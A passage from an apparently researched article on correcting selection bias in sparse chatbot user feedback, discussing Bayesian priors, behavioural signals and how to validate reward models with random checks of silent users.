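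In these comparisons, GPT-4 judged which text was more persuasive. On a sample of 200 pairs, it agreed with human judges about as much as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was low, around 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The guarantee's assumptions also don't fully match the experiments. A language model mostly writes new texts, which have zero chance of being assigned in an experiment with a fixed set of texts. The researchers estimated the assignment probabilities with a language model fine-tuned on the experiment's texts, and their guarantee for incorrect predictions depends on these probabilities being right.

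Random assignment solves only part of the problem for chatbot feedback. Paid annotators usually respond to everything they receive, but chatbot users would still choose whether to rate the answers assigned to them.

### Later methods and tests with real behaviour

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, from May 2026, models feedback separately for each topic. It acknowledges the identification problem that many combinations of quality and response rates fit the same counts equally well. To choose among them, it uses a Bayesian prior, an assumption made before seeing the ratings about which response rates are plausible. It estimates average quality and does not train a reward model.

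In tests on UltraFeedback with simulated selection, a loose prior on how response rates vary between topics brought the estimate within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth at every selection strength tested. The prior is based on two facts, one of which is roughly how often thumbs-up ratings arrive. A developer can read this from any feedback log.

This success depends on the simulated users behaving roughly as the prior expects. The log of 10,000 answers fits populations with 50%, 80% or 94% good answers, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings is 4% in all three. With the same prior and the same log, a Bayesian method gives the same estimate whichever population is real. Since 50% and 94% are 44 points apart, that estimate must be wrong by at least 22 points for at least one of those two populations.

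*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked workers' mouse movements and gaze as they read and rated chatbot responses. Readers produce these signals for every response they read, not just those they copy. But a model that combined the signals with text features had an R² of only about 0.05 when predicting a response's rating on a 1-to-5 scale.

The researchers suggest that some workers scored more generously than others, and they noticed that workers rarely changed their score within a session. When they also asked workers to compare each response with the previous one, workers favoured the current response in 70% of their answers. Such habits would make it harder to infer satisfaction from behaviour, even if every user gave a rating.

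Neither ImplicitRM nor the Bayesian method was tested on a real log with a random check of the silent users, like the one Marlin and colleagues carried out for songs. Copies held back for testing can't replace such a check, because both explanations of the 4% copy rate predict them equally well. But if half of all users are satisfied, 48% of uncopied answers satisfied the user, while if 80% are satisfied, the figure is 79%. Users' verdicts on 100 randomly chosen uncopied answers would be enough to distinguish the two. To test the reward model itself, a developer could draw half the sample from uncopied answers with high predicted rewards and half from those with low ones, then check whether users preferred the first group.
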